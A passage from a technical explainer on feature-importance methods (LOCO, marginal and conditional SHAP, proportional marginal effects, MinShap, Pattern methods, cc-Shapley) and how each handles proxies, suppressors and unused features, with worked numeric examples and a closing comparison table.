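- **Check what it adds to the other features.** Train the model again without it and measure how much the error on held-out rows rises. Statisticians call this rise LOCO, for "leave out covariates".

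| Output moves? | Associated with the target? | Adds information? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | unused; the credit comes from the value function |
| yes | yes | no | redundant proxy |
| yes | yes | yes | real feature, or proxy for a badly measured cause |
| yes | no | yes | suppressor, interaction or cancelled effect |
| yes | no | no | the model has fitted noise |

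For two of these rows, no test on the same data can determine whether the feature is a real cause, so the analyst has to ask how the data arose. When the data contain only a noisy reading of X1, the proxy X2 adds information just as a real cause would. A suppressor can produce exactly the same data as an XOR interaction, as in the encrypted message example.

The LOCO test also depends on the training method. On the proxy data, least squares has an error of 1 with or without X2. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 has an error of 1.37 with both features and 1.44 with X1 alone, because a model with two columns can spread its weights and avoid some of the penalty. X2 then appears useful even though it adds no information. Retuning the penalty for each set of features fixes this but takes more computation. To avoid that computation, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*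 keeps the tuned settings fixed, while noting that they may not suit the smaller model.

### Features the model does not use

If changing the irrelevant feature never changes the model's output, the simplest remedy is to recompute the explanation with marginal SHAP, which requires no retraining. For the model f = 2·x1 and the row where both features equal 1, this changes the SHAP value of X2 from 0.8 to 0 and that of X1 from 1.2 to 2.

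Herin and colleagues offer an alternative for people who want to keep the conditional distributions. Their proportional marginal effects divide up the variance of the output, as Shapley effects do, but by a different rule. For each feature, let w be the share of the output's variance that remains unexplained when all the other features are known. With two features, the shares are

PME₁ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

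PME₂ = w₂/(w₁ + w₂)

With more features, the method averages over the orders in which features can be added, as Shapley's formula does, but it weights the orders unequally, depending on the values of the coalitions formed along the way.

In the proxy data with f = 2·x1, knowing X1 leaves no variance unexplained, so w₂ = 0. Knowing only X2 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, so w₁ = 0.36. X1 therefore gets all of the variance, whereas Shapley effects give X2 32% of it. The rule works because it weights each feature by the variance left unexplained without it. Weighting by the variance each feature explains alone (100% for X1 and 64% for X2) would give X2 39%, more than its Shapley effect.

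Herin and colleagues prove that an input that isn't needed to determine the output gets zero credit, however strongly it correlates with the others. The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the rest. If X2 is a perfect copy of X1, w is zero for both, and their extended rule splits the credit equally between them, even if the model uses only X1.

The two rules also divide credit differently among features the model does use. Herin and colleagues study Y = X1 + β·X2 + X3, where X2 and X3 are correlated. With β = 3 and a correlation close to 1, Shapley effects give X2 and X3 47% each. Proportional marginal effects give them 85% and 9%, which reflects the difference in their coefficients.

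The exclusion property, which the statistician Ulrike Grömping and others studied in linear regression, is desirable for some purposes but not others. In the causal chain X → M → Y, X has a proportional marginal effect of zero in a model that uses only M. That is right for an engineer who wants to simplify the model, but wrong for a doctor who can treat X and not M. Herin and colleagues suggest computing both Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects. An input with a nonzero Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero is absent from the model but related to an input the model uses.

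*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* tests both measures on software that estimates the radiation dose to children's brains and bone marrow from CT scans. Proportional marginal effects ranked the eight uncertain inputs, such as the patient's age and the scanner's settings, more clearly than Shapley effects did, and the researchers concluded that the two were complementary.

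Proportional marginal effects cannot replace a SHAP chart for a single prediction, because they describe a whole population. Calculating them exactly also requires the explained variance of every coalition, which means 256 values for eight inputs. They help only with features the model does not use. In the ridge model, they cut the share of X2 from 43% to 18%, but in the suppressor data they raise it from 25% to 33%.

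### Keeping only features that add information

When the model uses a proxy, the natural replacement for a marginal-correlation filter is a filter on LOCO scores. In the proxy data, X2 scores 0, and X1 scores 1.44 because dropping it raises the error from 1 to 2.44.

Filtering by LOCO score also works in cases where no threshold on marginal correlation could. When Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise, the proxy X2 correlates more strongly with Y than the real feature X3 does, but the LOCO scores are 1.44 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3. The filter keeps interacting features, the drug-like feature whose effect cancels, and the suppressor, which scores 0.5 because the model predicts worse without it.

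Exact copies are the main danger. Dropping either copy loses no information, so both score zero, and an analyst who removes every low-scoring feature at once will lose the information they share. The safe procedure is backward elimination, which removes one feature at a time, then retrains the model and rescores the remaining features. Heinze and Dunkler also recommend it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare LOCO with Shapley values that divide up prediction accuracy. They consider a target that depends on X1 with coefficient β and on each of the other features with coefficient γ. If only β is non-zero and all d features are perfect copies, LOCO gives X1 zero and Shapley's formula gives it β²/d, so both make the one real cause look unimportant. If only γ is non-zero and the features are copies, LOCO still gives X1 zero, but the Shapley value is large although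 Y does not depend on X1. (They print it as γ²d². Sharing the credit equally among d copies gives γ²(d − 1)²/d, which is smaller but still grows with d.)

Correlation also shrinks the LOCO score of a real feature. In the proxy data, the score of X1 is 4·(1 − ρ²), which is 1.44 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 at ρ = 0.99. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot explain. For a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient, here 4, regardless of the correlation. They recommend this normalised LOCO over Shapley values for general use, because accurate Shapley values can require thousands of model fits and are also affected by correlation.

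Estimating LOCO with a flexible model can also be inaccurate when features are correlated. In one of their simulations the true coefficient was 5, and random forests underestimated it more as the correlation between the features rose. Their remedy is to fit a linear regression first and then fit a forest to its residuals.

Knockoffs, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, are another way to screen for added information. The analyst builds a synthetic copy of each feature without using the target, so that the copy relates to the other features as the original does. The method keeps a feature only if it is clearly more useful than its copy. A model that already has X1 gains nothing from X2 or its copy, so the method usually drops this proxy. Building good copies requires knowing how the features vary together, which is also the difficulty with conditional SHAP.

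None of these methods removes a proxy for a badly measured cause. With the noisy reading of X1, the normalised LOCO of X2 is 0.87. Measuring X1 more accurately would solve this, but a better filter would not.

### The minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* adds features in the same orders as Shapley values do, but scores each feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average. In the proxy data, X2 reduces the error by 2.56 if added first and by nothing if added after X1, so its score is 0. X1 reduces the error by 4 if added first and by 1.44 if added after X2, so its score is 1.44. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, only X3 gets a score above zero.

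A feature's LOCO score is its contribution when it is added last, while MinShap takes its smallest contribution across the orders in which features can be added. MinShap's theory assumes null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, the smallest contribution is zero exactly when the LOCO score is zero, so the two methods select the same features given unlimited data. The argument for MinShap is that with limited data, many noisy comparisons give a more reliable answer than one.

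The suppressor data violate the condition. X2 raises R² by 0 when it is added first and by 0.5 when it is added after X1. Its minimum is 0, so MinShap discards it and the model loses half of its R². More generally, every feature comes first in some order, so its score cannot exceed what it contributes alone. MinShap therefore drops every feature without a marginal association, including both XOR inputs and the drug whose effect cancels. It also drops redundant features.

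*MinShap* rules out these cases with two assumptions. The first is that the target does not cause any of the features. The paper describes this as standard in machine learning, but medical diagnosis routinely violates it because diseases cause symptoms and test results. The second is that no associations cancel by accident, which excludes XOR and the drug example.

Within those limits, MinShap did well in simulations. The researchers generated 3,000 rows with 20 features from each of four models, fitted them with XGBoost and repeated everything 100 times. LOCO tended to select too many features, and a test based on the residuals of two regressions tended to select too few. MinShap was more accurate than both. It was also more stable, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that every run selected the same features, against 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO.

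Repeating LOCO on random halves of the data and keeping the features it selected often matched MinShap on three of the four models but took much longer. With few rows, plain LOCO did better than MinShap, which missed too many real features.

The results on real data are less clear. On 1,599 red wines, MinShap with XGBoost selected the same four features in every cross-validation fold, with almost the same prediction error as LOCO. On house values in 20,640 Californian districts, MinShap with random forests kept only latitude, longitude and median income. The residual-based test kept seven features and had a lower error, 0.316 against 0.346, so at least some of the features that MinShap discarded were useful.

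MinShap also needs many model fits: up to 1,000 for 50 orders and 20 features, compared with 21 for one round of LOCO. It outputs a list of features to keep, so the analyst still has to train a final model and explain it.

### Removing the correlation or grouping it

Another approach is to ask how important a feature would be if it were independent of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, define this as the average of

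(μ(x, z) − μ₀(z))²

over values of x and z drawn independently. Here x is the feature, z stands for the others, μ is the best possible prediction and μ₀ is its average over x. For a linear relation, the result is the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature. In the proxy data X1 gets 4 and X2 gets 0. In the suppressor data X1 gets 2 and X2 gets 1, so the suppressor keeps its credit.

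Decorrelated importance has the same drawback as marginal SHAP, because independent draws produce rows that never occur. In one simulation in Verdinelli and Wasserman's 2023 paper, W is a standard normal variable, another feature is 3W² plus noise, and Y is 5W plus noise. The decorrelated importance of W was much too small because the model had to predict for combinations it had never seen. Ordinary LOCO doesn't have this problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain".

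Their 2021 paper also describes a simpler variant, which discards features that correlate above 0.5 with the feature under study and then computes LOCO. This variant would be a poor choice for removing proxies, because it would discard X1 when studying X2, and X2 would get the full 2.56 that it explains on its own.

If the analyst does not need separate credit for X1 and X2, Shapley's formula can treat them as a single player. In the ridge model, for the row where both features equal 1, marginal and conditional SHAP divide the credit differently, but the group gets 1.57 under both. In the suppressor data, for the row where both features equal 2, the group gets 0, which is correct because the prediction equals the average. Grouping should also make rankings more stable across random seeds, since the seed mostly affects how credit is divided within a group.

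Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, computing LOCO for the pair, and continuing to grow the group this way. If the score jumps when a near-copy joins the group, the single-feature score had understated the importance. Grouping cannot show a marketing team whether to act on advertising or on product usage if both are in the same group.

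### Suppressors

The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the suppressor data, the output is Y, so X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0.

The Pattern method is close to a marginal-correlation score, with the model's output in place of the target, and it has similar weaknesses. For f = 2·x1 on the proxy data, it gives X1 a score of 2 and X2 a score of 1.6, although the model doesn't use X2. However, it corrects the explanation without removing the suppressor from the model, so the predictions stay as accurate.

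Clark and colleagues' PatternGAM extends the idea to generalised additive models, nonlinear models that add up one curve per feature. Martin and Haufe describe such remedies as essentially refitting each feature to the target on its own, which protects against suppressors but misses information that features carry only jointly.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which works on one prediction at a time. It approximates the model near the row being explained with a linear one, using KernelSHAP or a similar method, then computes the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output among nearby training rows. It uses that output instead of the true label because covariance with the label would describe the task rather than the model.

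Their small example combines XOR with a suppressor. The signals s1 and s2 are independent, the class depends on whether their signs match, and the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. A good classifier uses the product (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). Near any row, the weights of its linear approximation satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x3 with the linear model's output is the variance of d times that sum, so x3 gets zero credit while x1 and x2 keep theirs.

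This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and these differ within a narrow neighbourhood. In the plain suppressor data, weighting nearby rows by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature gives X1 a score of 0.67 and X2 a score of −0.33. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores become nearly proportional to the original weights and the correction disappears, so a more local explanation gives less protection from suppressors.

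Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial 64 × 64 pixel images whose class depended on the position, sign or shape of a block pattern. It clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two nonlinear tasks. With correlated noise and shapes that moved and rotated, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the model. In the examples they show, it also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME did.

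However, they tuned every method's settings to match the known answers on validation images. Real problems have no such answers, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. PatternLocal also needs training data near each row and assumes that a given input, such as a pixel, means roughly the same thing in every row.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley deals with collider bias directly. It observes the feature under study, as conditional SHAP does, but sets the other features by hand:

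E( Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ) − E( Y | do(S) )

Here do(S) means fixing the features in S by hand, which cuts their link to their usual causes. Shapley's formula then averages these differences. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose reading by hand, the reading would carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate intake gets zero in every coalition. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature without a path of association to the target gets zero. In their BMI example, cc-Shapley gives a high BMI positive values, whereas ordinary Shapley values were mostly negative.

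With the cc-Shapley correction, the values no longer add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. The patient who ate the large breakfast has about a 2% probability of diabetes, compared with 15% on average. cc-Shapley gives glucose about +0.17 and breakfast 0, so the chart shows a positive total even though the patient's risk is 13 percentage points below average. Ordinary Shapley values add up correctly because they give breakfast about −0.30. The zero is still better for a reader who wants to know whether breakfast on its own is informative about diabetes.

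The result also depends on the assumed causes. In the suppressor data, for the row where both features equal 2, X1 gets 0.5 if X2 is the hum itself. If X2 is the reading of a second microphone, setting that reading by hand does not change X1, so X1 gets 1. The method does not cover this second case because it assumes that no hidden variable influences several features.

Someone therefore has to supply a causal graph. Martin and Haufe recovered graphs automatically for 3,000 simulated linear models, which was possible because of a special kind of noise, but they acknowledge that expert knowledge is usually necessary. On measurements of eight proteins with a known graph, cc-Shapley values agreed better with the one-feature associations than ordinary Shapley values did. The method is designed to produce this agreement, so it is weak evidence that the values are right. As written, the calculation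 takes about 2,000 model fits for eight features.

cc-Shapley does not fix the problem for proxies. In the proxy data, it gives X2 a value of 0.8 whether X1 causes X2 or X2 causes X1, because observing X2 provides information about Y.

### Dropping features with small SHAP values

An analyst can also ignore the target and drop the features with the shortest SHAP bars. With marginal SHAP, this has an advantage over a marginal-correlation filter because the model was fitted to all the features together. For example, take a ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 fitted to Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise. The proxy X2 gets a bar of 0.40 and the real feature X3 gets 0.53, so a threshold between them drops X2 and keeps X3. If the coefficient of X3 were 0.5 instead of 1, its bar would be 0.27 and X2 would wrongly rank above it.

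*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg) describes a more basic problem. A function can clearly depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero in every row of the data, because the model's behaviour on rows that never occur can hide the dependence.

In a made-up example, two features, x1 and x2, take the values 1, 2 and 3. In a third of the rows both equal 3, and in the rest each is 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. The model returns −1 if x2 = 1, 1 if x2 = 2 and 0 if x2 = 3, except that it returns 5 for x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, and −5 for x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. Neither of these two combinations ever occurs.

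On every real row, x2 alone determines the prediction. For the row where both equal 1, marginal SHAP uses v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = −1. But v({2}) is the average of −1, −1 and 5, which is 1. So

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = 0

and X1 gets the whole −1. The same happens in every other real row, so X2 has no bar at all. An analyst who drops X2 and retrains on these predictions will get a model that always returns 0.

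Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled table includes combinations of values that are impossible in the original data, and these reveal the hidden dependence. In the example, X2 gets a bar of 0.67. The researchers prove that a small average over the shuffled rows justifies discarding the feature, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP, even where it approximates the true SHAP values badly.

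The guarantee covers pruning inputs that the function barely depends on, but not the error of keeping a feature that the data do not need. Shuffling leaves the proxy's bar in the ridge model at 0.40 and the suppressor's bar at 0.80, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model does not depend on the rest of the row.

### Using a better model

Any remedy that retrains or explains a model depends on how well that model has learned the data. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) tests this with simulated data. Tabular foundation models are pretrained and predict new rows using a table's labelled rows as context, without further training. The study compares them with boosted trees and the elastic net on four definitions of importance: whether the best prediction needs the feature, what the feature contributes alone, what it adds to all the others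 (which LOCO estimates), and its Shapley share of the accuracy.

The foundation models generally recovered feature importance as well as the established methods, and often better. Their advantage was clearest in measuring what a feature contributes alone. In measuring what a feature adds to the others, they improved the ranking and the estimated sizes on average, but they were often only about as good at identifying which features mattered. These newer models therefore make marginal screening more accurate, but it still can't distinguish proxies from features that matter. Measuring what each feature adds to the others would reveal the proxies, but the models help less with that.

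One of the study's examples shows why the definitions must be kept separate. Let Z and W be independent standard normal variables, let Y = Z·W + noise, and let Q be a proxy whose correlation with Z is ρ. None of the three predicts Y on its own, so a marginal screen drops them all. Given the others, Z adds 1 − ρ², W adds 1 and Q adds nothing. Shapley's formula still gives Q a share of ρ²/6, because Q helps to predict Y when W is known and Z is not. The researchers do not count this share as an error, and they recommend choosing the definition based on the decision being made. For example, a feature's value on its own matters to someone looking for a cheap substitute measurement, while its added value matters to someone deciding whether to collect another measurement.

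### The remedies compared

The table shows what happens to the irrelevant feature under each remedy. "Removes" means the analyst drops the feature and retrains the model. The other entries describe the credit the feature gets in the explanation.

| Remedy | Unused feature | Proxy the model uses | Suppressor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-correlation filter | keeps it if the correlation is strong | keeps it if the correlation is strong | removes it and loses accuracy | loses interactions and cancelled effects |
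| Marginal SHAP | zero | credit remains | credit remains | impossible rows |
| Proportional marginal effects | zero, except for exact copies | credit remains | credit remains | no explanation of single predictions |
| LOCO filter, one feature at a time | removes it if redundant | removes it if redundant | keeps it | repeated retraining |
| MinShap | removes it if redundant | removes it if redundant | removes it and loses accuracy | many model fits; loses some interactions |
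| Decorrelated importance | zero if redundant | zero if redundant and the fit is good | credit remains | unreliable where data are sparse |
| Grouping | shares one value with its group | shares one value with its group | shares one value with its group | no answer within the group |
| Pattern methods | gives credit | gives credit | zero for linear models, reduced for others | nearby training data for PatternLocal |
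| cc-Shapley | gives credit | gives credit | zero | causal graph; values no longer add up |
| Filter on marginal SHAP, shuffled columns | removes it | keeps it unless its bar is short | keeps it unless its bar is short | impossible rows |
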